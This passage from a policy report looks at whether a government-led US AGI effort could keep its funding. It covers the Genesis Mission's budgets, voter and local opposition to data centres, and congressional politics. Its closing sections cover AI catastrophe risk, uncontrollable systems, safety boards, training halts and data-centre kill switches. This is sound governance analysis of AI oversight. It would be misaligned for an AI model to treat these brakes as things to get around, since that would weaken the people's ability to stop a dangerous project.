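The main recent test of what Congress will pay for is the Genesis Mission, a much smaller effort. President Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025, putting the Energy Department in charge of a national effort to speed up science with AI. The order called the task "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", as quoted in Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. According to McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025),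 members of the administration also compared its scale to Apollo's.

Genesis aims to apply AI to scientific problems, not to build AGI. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that connects supercomputers, laboratory equipment, AI systems and scientific data. Researchers use it for problems such as fusion, new materials and chip design. By October 2026 the department was calling the AI in these projects "Super Intelligence", but the work it described was still applying AI to particular scientific problems. The *Hamiltonian Journal* essay, by a student who wants a national AGI programme, argues for a separate consortium of companies because Genesis was not designed to build AGI.

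The Genesis Mission's official goal is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. This is much harder to check than a Moon landing, because economists disagree about how to measure research productivity. The deadline also falls years after Trump's term ends. Although the mission's rhetoric resembles the Manhattan Project's, its goal is therefore more like that of federal energy research.

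#### Awards and pledges

| Date announced | Money | What kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million | Awards for AI in science, mostly at national laboratories |
| July 2026 | About $293 million | 278 projects selected for negotiation |
| October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger awards |
| By November 2026 | More than $5 billion | Pledges by federal agencies |
| By November 2026 | $2.5 billion | Industry pledges, including computing and access to AI models |

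The first awards appeared within three weeks of the order (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025). The Department of Energy could move that quickly because it was using money it already had. The July projects involved 342 institutions, including 142 universities and 157 companies (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects*, 2026). The department reserved the right to drop any of them before issuing the money. The October awards included one to Commonwealth Fusion Systems for a computer model of its SPARC reactor (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards*, 2026).

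Spreading the work this widely gives many legislators a local recipient to defend. But one nuclear energy project received $60 million of the July money, and the other 277 average less than $1 million each. Few institutions would lose much if Genesis ended, so *K*, the political damage from stopping, is probably still low. The Super Collider had a similar weakness because its work was split into thousands of small orders across dozens of states.

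The pledges are larger than the awards and less certain. AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026) reported that the Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion from fiscal 2027. Most of that pledge therefore depended on money Congress had not appropriated. Some agencies may have counted work they had already planned. Google offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. A donor can value such gifts at list price even though they cost it less to provide. Industry's total of $2.5 billion is about a third of 1% of the four largest companies' planned capital spending for 2026.

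#### The $1.2 billion that Congress did not provide

For fiscal 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would run Genesis and support supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. The office had received no funding in earlier years. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes the office's planned work but does not break down the $1.2 billion by machine or activity.

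Appropriators in both chambers rejected the request (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). The House bill increased spending on AI and computing elsewhere in the department, so opposition to AI is a poor explanation for the rejection (Picon, May 2026, *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill*). The House committee also expressed support for Genesis, but asked for more detail on its costs and the infrastructure it would need, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

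The White House's plan to pay for the office probably did more harm. The Congressional Research Service explains that the $1.2 billion would come from unspent money in the 2021 infrastructure law. The White House also wanted to cut the department's Office of Science, which funds much of the country's physics research, by $1.1 billion, or 13%. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) treats the new office's money as a reallocation from the Office of Science. House appropriators rejected both changes, leaving the AI office unfunded and giving the Office of Science $8.53 billion, $275 million more than the year before. In effect, they were willing to fund scientific computing through an office they knew, whose other programmes had their own supporters.

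Some scientists and former officials worry that Genesis will grow at the expense of other research, a complaint similar to one that critics made about the Super Collider. Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the Biden White House's science office, said Genesis should be part of a larger research portfolio and not replace other agencies' work, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads Genesis, disputes reports that his office is diverting research money to it, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

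The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft energy bill on 12 November. It recommended a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. This is 39% of the $1.2 billion request, though the comparison is rough because the request covered only one office. It is less than 0.4% of the annual cost of an effort at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

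#### Waiting for a 2027 budget

On its first anniversary, Genesis was funded by a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December 2026, so the proposed AI office had no money. According to Trapnell, the White House had suggested another extension to 31 March, while some Democrats wanted one ending in February.

As of 7 December, Senate leaders wanted to combine stopgap funding with the annual defence policy bill, a farm bill and other measures, while House leaders preferred a separate funding bill, according to Rosenberg (2026), in *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*. The next day House appropriators published a bipartisan bill that included only two of the twelve regular full-year spending bills, one for Congress itself and one for military construction and veterans. The energy bill was not included, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee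 Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). If Congress passes the measure in that form, Genesis will begin 2027 on stopgap money, more than a year after the order that created it.

Gil has said the mission needs larger appropriations and a bipartisan law to survive political changes, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). A law would make it harder for the next president to abolish the mission without Congress, but Congress could still underfund it, as it did fusion research after the 1980 act.

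### Edinburgh's supercomputer

Britain's budget process gives the cabinet much more control than the American process does, because a government with a majority in Parliament can normally pass its spending plans. This makes a stalled budget unlikely, but it leaves a project more exposed to a change of government.

In October 2023 the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale supercomputer, which can do at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. The expected cost was about £800 million. Labour won the July 2024 election and in August shelved the supercomputer, along with £500 million for a network of AI computers. Ministers said the previous government had promised the money without budgeting for it. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million on a building to house the supercomputer.

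In June 2025 the same Labour government restored the project with up to £750 million. A change of party explains the timing of the cancellation but not the reversal. By then, ministers had made AI central to their plans for economic growth. The university's building may also have helped, since having a site ready lowered the remaining cost.

The interruption harmed the computer project less than a similar delay would harm a tunnel or a reactor. If computing per pound improved by 30% a year, the rate Berg and Ho use for dollars, £750 million in mid-2025 would buy over 40% more computing than £800 million in October 2023. Researchers still lost time they could have spent using the machine, and the largest private systems grew much faster than 30% a year. A science computer is still useful after that kind of delay, but a government laboratory trying to lead the world in AI might not catch up.

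### The European Union's seven-year budget

The European Union sets spending ceilings for seven years at a time, currently 2021 to 2027. It adopts a budget every year within those ceilings, which all the member governments have approved, so a national election can't easily remove the EU's share of a computing project. EuroHPC, the partnership through which the EU and national governments buy supercomputers, has a budget of about €7 billion for the period. It also supports "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to those machines.

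European governments agreed the current budget ceilings in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. In 2025, the European Commission announced that it wanted to raise €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, much larger sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The budget had no dedicated line for them. The Commission planned to draw the first public money from existing programmes and to rely heavily on national governments and private investors.

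The European Commission has proposed spending about €51 billion on digital technology, including AI computing, from 2028 to 2034. Member governments must approve the overall EU budget unanimously, so sponsors of the gigafactories have to win one very difficult negotiation instead of seven easier annual ones. The money should then be fairly safe, but chips bought in 2028 would be due for replacement around 2032, with two years of the budget still to run.

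## Who would support or oppose a government AI effort

In 2026, House and Senate appropriators turned down $1.2 billion for a new federal AI office. An effort at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about a hundred times as much every year. Its sponsors would be asking for that money when most Americans think AI is developing too fast.

### Voters

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In late September, 64% said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, a quarter said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. Even if everyone in the last two groups backed a government programme to speed up AI, they would be only a third of the public.

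Support for controlling AI is much broader. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026) reports an October survey in which University of Southern California researchers asked 2,980 people whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI and data centres. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll by Navigator Research, a progressive polling group, on whether people wanted more regulation.

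| Answer | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC) | 64% | 76% | – | 54% |
| Government does too little to regulate AI (USC) | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Government does too little to regulate data centres (USC) | 78% | 88% | 73% | 69% |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator) | 66% | 74% | 56% | 61% |

People who use AI every day are only slightly less supportive of rules, with 73% telling the USC researchers that the government does too little. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans wanted the government to give high priority to promoting innovation, as well as to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, which suggests that voters are not simply hostile to the technology.

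Someone who wants the government to regulate AI may not want it to build AI. In the USC survey, 59% of people did not trust the national government at all to act in society's interest on data centres, and 71% did not trust big technology companies at all. Navigator found that people most trusted independent experts, outside both government and the industry, to regulate AI. In another poll, described in MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of voters favoured regulation by a bipartisan government agency. These answers are consistent if people want a regulator at some distance from both politicians and companies. A government that both built and regulated AGI would have the conflict of interest that helped end the Atomic Energy Commission.

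In a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, 69% supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund, according to *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article warns that question wording can affect the answers. People might also feel differently about a $128 billion yearly programme, because it would cost nearly $1,000 per American household, while the stock proposal would take the money from shareholders.

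Apollo kept its funding through years when around half the public thought the government was spending too much on space, so unfavourable polls would not rule out an AGI effort. But an AGI effort may need to build large data centres, which use a lot of electricity, in towns that have voted to keep them out, and Apollo did not face that problem.

### Towns that don't want the building

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Its one win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

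Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned all data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The count probably overstates national opposition, because a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where residents have already organised. Citizens started more than half of the measures (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Still, in an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so opposition isn't confined to a few towns.

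Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use, noise, air pollution and the loss of land. Mahoney connects the votes to a longer fight by Black communities, notably in Memphis, over who has to live beside polluting industry. Opponents also objected to tax breaks. Texas exempts data centres from sales tax, which is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), a local organiser said that rural voters had linked these tax breaks to the closure of their schools.

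The states that competed to host the Super Collider expected some prestige and thousands of jobs, many of them permanent. A data centre usually needs few staff once it is running, and much of its cost goes on chips made elsewhere. People living nearby have to put up with its noise and electricity demand, even though people everywhere can use the AI. In the continuation rule, local jobs normally raise *K*, the political damage from stopping. A district that never wanted the data centre adds little to *K*, and its representative might gain votes by ending the project.

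A public purpose doesn't necessarily win a project local support. The University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory plan a $1.25 billion computing centre in Ypsilanti Township for medicine, energy, national security and other research. In November the university's governing board approved $785 million of construction costs by 7 votes to 1, according to Giella (2026), in *Michigan community vows to fight back against billion dollar "data center"*. The university insists that the project is a research hub, not a data centre, and promised the area $5 million over five years, about 0.4% of the project's cost. Township officials replied that they didn't want its community benefits (Allnutt, 2026, *‘We don't want your community benefits’*) and vowed to keep fighting. They had already complained that too many details were secret, according to Gardner (2026), in *U-M affirms Ypsilanti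 $1.2B computing center site; township officials vow fight*. Secrecy would be much harder to avoid at a site holding the country's most valuable AI models.

Berg and Ho's national project would need about 150 times the 50 megawatts that the Michigan centre would start with. Local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land, so it could avoid a town's ban by building at places like Oak Ridge, where people have worked on secret projects since 1942. But the project would still draw on a regional grid, and customers across several states might blame it for their electricity bills.

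### Both parties are split

Democrats won the House and the Senate in the November midterms, leaving the government divided for the rest of Trump's term, according to NPR's *Democrats win the Senate, setting up divided government* (2026). Races called by 10 November gave them at least 250 House seats and 54 Senate seats, according to the law firm K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026).

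Those majorities can refuse to fund a presidential AGI programme, but they can't easily impose one of their own, because overriding a veto takes 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Any large new effort before 2029 would therefore probably need support from both Trump and a good number of Democrats. Lewis's finding that agencies are safer under divided government offers some reassurance about existing programmes, but not about a new one that still needs a law and a budget.

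The elections also change who writes the spending bills. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, lost her seat, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska wants to be its senior Republican, according to *Murkowski vying for ranking member on Senate Appropriations Committee* (Rowe, 2026). Patty Murray, the committee's vice chair, is the obvious Democratic candidate to lead it. House committees usually reflect the balance of the chamber, so Democrats should have a comfortable majority on House Appropriations too. If stopgap funding runs into 2027, the new Congress will decide how much Genesis receives for the rest of the year.

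Zoe Lofgren, who is seeking the chair of the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). She also promises to investigate how the administration has treated science. The committee could help authorize an AGI effort but could not fund it. Senator Ed Markey expects technology executives to receive a very large number of subpoenas. An AGI effort that began as an agreement between the White House and a few companies would probably attract some of them.

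Democrats disagree about what they want from AI. Lofgren's position leaves room for more federal research, but the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine, Keisha Lance Bottoms and Hannah Pingree, have both called for a pause on data-centre construction. Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates Georgia's utilities. A Democratic senator who supported a national project could find Democratic officials at home trying to stop the data centres it required. It is unclear how firmly the two governors would hold to a pause in office. Ruddock, who welcomes the results, concedes that a single issue rarely decides a statewide race.

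Republicans are also divided over AI. The White House has promoted AI and resisted regulation, while Republican legislators have tried to constrain the industry over jobs and child safety. The White House rebuffed them each time, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has used his show to attack AI companies for destroying jobs and concentrating power. Republicans who distrust AI companies might want the government to restrain them, but many would be reluctant to give federal officials control of the technology.

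Trump and Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, have both supported public stakes in AI companies, though Sanders wants far more control. They agree that the public should share in the profits, a popular idea that needs no large appropriation. This does not mean that both would support a government programme to build AGI.

### Contractors, laboratories and researchers

National laboratories would gain from a large contract programme, as would companies that sell chips, cloud computing, power equipment and construction services. These companies can sell to anyone who builds data centres. Their support might weaken if the government used priority orders to divert equipment from their commercial customers, who currently buy much more than the government does.

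Frontier laboratories have more to lose. A contract would bring them income, but a merged project would take away their control of their models, staff and customers. A laboratory that had fallen behind might accept this to gain access to the leader's work, but the leader would have little reason to agree. Even an ordinary contract can threaten a company's independence, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

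The heads of these companies have also asked for government action. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft warned Congress that AI was making biological weapons too easy to create. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) describes later calls by company leaders for a slowdown and regulation. Zoë Baird, a former Commerce Department official, thinks such warnings should end the debate about whether the government needs to act, because industries rarely ask to be regulated.

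The industry's warnings are significant, but they are poor evidence that it would support nationalisation. Rules that applied to every company would let a worried one slow down without falling behind a rival and, unlike nationalisation, would let it keep its shareholders. The industry is also less united than the warnings suggest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that spent millions of dollars supporting the industry's interests in the midterms, though Ruddock thinks the spending achieved little.

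Without researchers, the government would have trouble using its chips. Private laboratories pay far more than the civil service, though a joint venture could avoid civil service pay scales. Many leading researchers are foreign citizens, some of whom could not get a security clearance. Other researchers might dislike military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. Physicists on the Manhattan Project accepted the army's secrecy partly because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. AI researchers who thought the government project was the most dangerous one could work elsewhere, unless it had absorbed the other projects.

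### What the security agencies already buy

The Pentagon already buys from the frontier AI labs. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Since 2022 it has also bought cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under contracts worth up to $9 billion in total. The four AI contracts are worth at most $800 million together, less than 1% of what the government would spend in one year if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP.

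The Pentagon's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it mainly wants to use the best models without suppliers deciding how it may use them, which was the purpose of Hegseth's "any lawful use" order. Officials also worry about theft and about suppliers changing a model after the government has come to rely on it. Government-held copies of commercial models, secure computing sites and stricter contracts could address many of these concerns without a public laboratory.

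Security agencies would probably support gradual control or a large contract programme. Their support for a full AGI project would depend partly on whose budget paid for it. Taking $128 billion a year from defence would use about 13% of discretionary defence spending, and the armed services would want to protect their funding for ships and aircraft.

### China as the rival

Fear of China already helps secure funding for particular technologies, as it probably did for chip factories and the Moon programme. Legislators could make the same argument for an AGI effort, probably with more urgency.

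In 1961 no private company was planning to land people on the Moon, so beating the Soviets there required a government programme. American companies are already racing to build more capable AI. A legislator who fears China can vote for chip subsidies, export controls or faster power connections and leave companies to build the models. Rivalry with China is a reason to support a state-led effort only if companies can't protect their work or won't build something the government needs.

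The contest also lacks a goal as clear as Apollo's. Experts might argue for months about whether a model was AGI, and a lead could disappear with the next release. In the AP-NORC poll, the parties were more divided over competition with other countries than over human control of AI, so safety may be a stronger basis for a bipartisan programme than the rivalry. A Chinese model that clearly outperformed every American one could change opinion quickly, as Gagarin's flight changed Kennedy's. A serious accident would also create pressure, but more likely for restrictions than for a faster national project.

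Baird already wants the United States to make agreements with China while keeping America's lead in AI. She argues that China has its own reasons to avoid losing control of the technology. An agreement to limit AI could undermine a project whose purpose was to win the race, much as Kennedy's proposal for a joint Moon expedition threatened Apollo. It could also give the government new work, because China would have little reason to trust American laboratories until inspectors had checked what they were training.

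## Designing an AGI effort to last, and keeping the power to stop it

In December 2026, a state-led AGI effort would struggle to win a majority in Congress. If a shock such as a Chinese breakthrough created that majority, the sponsors would want to protect the effort before opinion changed again. The same protections could keep a dangerous project running, so the founding law would also have to settle who could stop it and keep that power in force for as long as the project had funding.

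### What sponsors can write into the law

| Design choice | What it protects against | Main cost | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute instead of an executive order | A new president ending the effort alone | Slow to pass and to correct | Fairly strong |
| Multi-year or advance appropriations | Shutdowns and stopgaps | Less control for later Congresses | Fairly strong, but untested for AI |
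| Revolving fund | The yearly vote | A reason to put sales first | Moderate |
| Public corporation | Civil service pay and purchasing rules | Weaker scrutiny | Mixed |
| Standing bipartisan committee | Ignorance and distrust in Congress | Members may become promoters | One close precedent |
| Independent cost estimates | Low opening prices | A higher price at the start | Good for accuracy, weak for survival |
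| Staged milestones | Paying for everything too early | Pressure to declare success | Moderate |
| Several suppliers | One company failing or refusing | Duplication, and more models to secure | Moderate |
| Foreign partners | Cancellation for domestic reasons | Slower decisions | Mixed |

A president can undo an executive order with one signature, but repealing a statute takes another law. Lewis found that agencies with a statutory basis faced about half the annual risk of ending as other agencies, though this may be because Congress writes laws for the agencies it values most. Statutes also take longer to put in place. In September 2026 some House Democrats wanted to put off a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Nor does a statute guarantee money. Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment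 in 1995 and the office closed, although the 1972 act that created it is still law. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants Congress to rebuild the expertise it lost with the office.

An advance appropriation is money that Congress votes in one year for an agency to spend in a later one. Congress has funded veterans' hospitals this way for more than a decade, and they stayed open during the 2013 shutdown. As with full funding, a later Congress can take the money back only by passing a law. An advance appropriation for an AI programme should leave the choice of equipment open, because a list drawn up in 2027 would be out of date by 2030.

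A revolving fund lets an agency spend what it earns without a new appropriation. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public corporation, has paid for its power plants since 1959 mainly from electricity sales and bonds. This kept its investments out of the annual appropriations vote, but the Authority finished only seven of the 17 reactors it planned. An AI laboratory funded by sales would have to compete with commercial models, which would give it a reason to release new models early. A public corporation could pay researchers more than the civil service does, but it would have less protection from the White House than its legal form suggests. In 2025, President Trump dismissed enough of the Authority's directors to leave its board without a quorum.

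The obvious model for a standing committee is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had expertise but also became a promoter of atomic energy. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a joint committee to deal with AI systems that automate AI research. Baird would start with a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, company representatives and outside experts, which would make its first report within six months. A temporary commission is less likely to become attached to a programme, but it disbands before most of the hard decisions are made.

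Independent estimates have more effect when a law sets the consequences of exceeding them. Under the Nunn-McCurdy rules, the Pentagon must end a weapons programme after very large cost growth unless the defence secretary certifies that it should continue. In 2024 the estimate for the Sentinel nuclear missile rose by 81%, to about $141 billion, and the secretary certified that the programme should continue. NASA has a stricter rule. If a project's development cost grows by more than 30%, NASA must stop spending on it after 18 months unless Congress authorizes it to continue.

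Staged milestones let Congress fund one useful stage at a time, but someone must be able to tell whether the project has met them. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. Lee contrasts this with a forecasting panel that defined AGI as beating the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. An independent tester could use the panel's definition to determine that a model is not AGI.

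NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 to carry astronauts, and having two suppliers proved useful. When Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble on its first crewed flight in 2024, the two astronauts eventually came home in a SpaceX capsule. Competing AI suppliers would give the government a similar fallback if one supplier refused to accept its terms, though each would hold models that a spy could steal.

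Foreign partners can make cancellation diplomatically awkward, but Congress still controls the American share of the money, as ITER's members discovered. *An international project to develop AGI*, by the research organisation Forethought, includes a draft treaty with detailed rules based on the Intelsat model. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the eight other founding members would hold 15% between them. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds. The founders would together hold 67%, just over that threshold, so the United States would have to persuade nearly all of them or find votes elsewhere. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could disable the data centres.

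### Two budgets or twelve

How much of this protection an AGI effort needs depends on how long it takes. Suppose its first money arrives for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, and the annual termination risk is 10%. The survival formula gives these results:

| AGI arrives by the end of | Budgets to survive | Presidential elections | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2029 | 2 | 1 | 81% |
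| Fiscal 2039 | 12 | 3 | 28% |
| Fiscal 2050 | 23 | 6 | 9% |

A project could face a 5% risk of cancellation each year and still have a 90% chance of surviving two budgets. Many ordinary programmes keep their risk that low. A sponsor who expected AGI by 2029 could therefore do without elaborate protection and concentrate on getting started.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects it sooner. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The main evidence is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping.

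In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts much of METR's finding but argues that faster AI research is evidence only that companies can automate AI research. It is little evidence that the resulting systems will quickly master fields where data are slow to collect. The panel that Lee describes, surveyed in spring 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for AGI.

These dates partly describe different things, since replacing AI researchers is a narrower achievement than outperforming experts at nearly everything. Recent progress somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that professional-quality forecasters had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. That is a reason to give the 2050 date less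 weight, but a good forecasting record over 18 months doesn't settle the disagreement about what happens after companies automate their research.

If the short forecasts are right, a new public laboratory would probably contribute little to building AGI, because its first appropriation might arrive only weeks before AGI did. The government would have to work with whatever companies had already built.

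The government would still have to secure those systems, inspect them and decide who could use them, under many later presidents. The army built the first plutonium works at Hanford in about two years, but the clean-up, which began in 1989, still costs roughly $3 billion a year. Even if an AGI effort needed to survive only one presidential election to finish its model, it might need to survive ten to look after it, when enthusiasm for building it had faded. So on short timelines, the money for oversight needs more protection than the money for construction.

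### The case against durability

The continuation rule, *pV* + *K* > *C*, leaves out the harm that a successful project might do. For AGI, let *q* be the chance of a disaster and *D* the damage it would cause. A legislature that took both into account would continue only if

*pV* + *K* > *C* + *qD*

Suppose the expected benefit, *pV*, is $500 billion and the remaining cost, *C*, is $300 billion. If the probability of disaster, *q*, is 1% and the damage, *D*, is $25 trillion, the expected loss is another $250 billion, so on the merits the effort should stop. But if avoiding the political trouble of stopping, *K*, is worth $60 billion to legislators, they continue. Contracts and jobs that protect the effort from a careless cancellation also raise *K* when there is a good reason to cancel. Legislators would know *C* fairly well but could only guess at *q*, which makes the danger easier to ignore.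 No dollar figure for *D* would adequately account for human extinction.

Secrecy makes *q* even harder to judge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that some Manhattan Project scientists later blamed their lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. An AGI effort could make the same mistake about China. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore keep the people who assess foreign programmes strictly separate from the people building AGI, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify moving faster.

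#### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would change if Western governments merged frontier AI development. Some of the benefits are the ones Aschenbrenner expects: less racing between American laboratories, more money for security and perhaps a longer lead over China. But China might respond by merging its own laboratories or trying harder to steal the model. It would also be harder to slow down a project that politicians had justified as a race, even if it had a comfortable lead.

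A simple calculation supports having only one project. If four independent projects each had a 5% chance of building a system that nobody could control, the chance that at least one would do so is about 19%. This is the Warp Speed calculation in reverse, because here a single failure could be catastrophic. The argument assumes that a sole project would be run no more recklessly than each of the four, which is the point in dispute.

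Forethought worries most that a single project would give its leaders too much power. They would have the best AI, close ties to the president and no competitor with the expertise to expose them. Governments could reduce this danger by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models. But Forethought points out that the people in charge could reverse this policy, whereas competing companies have to keep selling to survive. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is probably harmful. Forethought's draft treaty is more favourable to an international project, partly because countries that feared one another would insist on checks, though its author has since become more hesitant.

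If the greatest danger of an AGI project is the power it gives the people who run it, durability is itself a disadvantage. The managers of a badly run AGI project might become able to prevent anyone from closing it, whereas a badly run particle accelerator wastes money until somebody closes it.

### Brakes for a central project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether to centralise, and asks how to make a central project safer. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Any of these staff could halt a training run. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do, and a board of technical experts would make the final decision.

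An act of Congress would give the board its authority. A supermajority would have to approve each new step:

- starting to train a large model
- moving from the first phase of training to later ones
- letting the project's own staff use the model
- giving the model access to more data, computers or other systems

Before each vote, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step was acceptably safe. Without one, the model would go no further. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses. The project's sponsors would have to tell the legislators funding it at the start that its own rules would probably stop it, because if the sponsors promised uninterrupted progress, the first pause would look like a failure.

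Her main model for appointing the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members, no more than three from one party. She would give the AGI board binding powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the energy secretary can reject the safety board's advice. Even those powers may not be enough to keep the board independent. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of the commission, before his term ended.

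#### A slower path

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends "Plan A" to avoid the race the group forecasts. The United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, from 2030 to 2040. Companies in several countries would publish their research methods, but not their finished models, so that outsiders could spot dangerous work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this openness, arguing that people could learn what was frightening and stop doing it.

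*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* assumes that the agreement will eventually fail. It argues that a complete halt would probably collapse within a decade or so and start a more dangerous race, and recommends using the time for slow, supervised progress instead. The plan also aims to keep that progress reversible. China would build new data centres in Canada and America would build its own in Mongolia, leaving each country's centres exposed to the other's forces. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its computers rather than let the rival seize them.

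The arrangement is clever but fragile. If the destruction failed, the world would have more computing power for a race than without the plan. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* raises the concern that the two governments could begin with Plan A and then switch to a more authoritarian version. The designers' reply to another critic, *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, says that they propose neither de facto nationalisation nor a global central planner.

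Timing may be the larger problem. In the scenario, the two countries reach their agreement in 2029. That date was plausible when the group published the scenario in July 2026, but under its November forecasts, AI might match top experts at almost everything before the negotiators meet.

### Making the power to stop as durable as the money

Oversight bodies usually have fewer defenders than the programmes they watch. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, employed around 200 people and had no factories in any legislator's district. A founding law can compensate by making construction depend on inspection. It could, for example, forbid the project to start a large training run while the board lacked a quorum or the inspectors lacked funding. Legislators who wanted the project's contracts would then have to fund the inspectors too.

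Renewal dates work in a similar way, because the project stops unless Congress votes to continue it. Congress can't give one chamber the power to halt the work later, because the Supreme Court struck down that kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). But it can make the project's authority expire, or withhold money until both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it. The Defense Production Act's lapses in 2025 show that authority can also expire by accident, so an AGI law should let only the authority to train new models lapse, and keep guards and inspectors at work.

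Outside inspection lasts longer when the inspectors don't depend on the goodwill of the people running the project. At Hanford, Washington state has a binding clean-up agreement with the Energy Department and has gone to court over missed deadlines. A state that hosted an AI site could have similar rights to inspect and sue. So could foreign partners, whom a president would find hard to dismiss.

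A fund for closing the project would also help. If it guaranteed workers several months' pay and settled suppliers' contracts, fewer people would lose badly from a stop, so *K* would fall. A later Congress that was determined to repeal these rules still could, but it would have to do so openly, by a vote.

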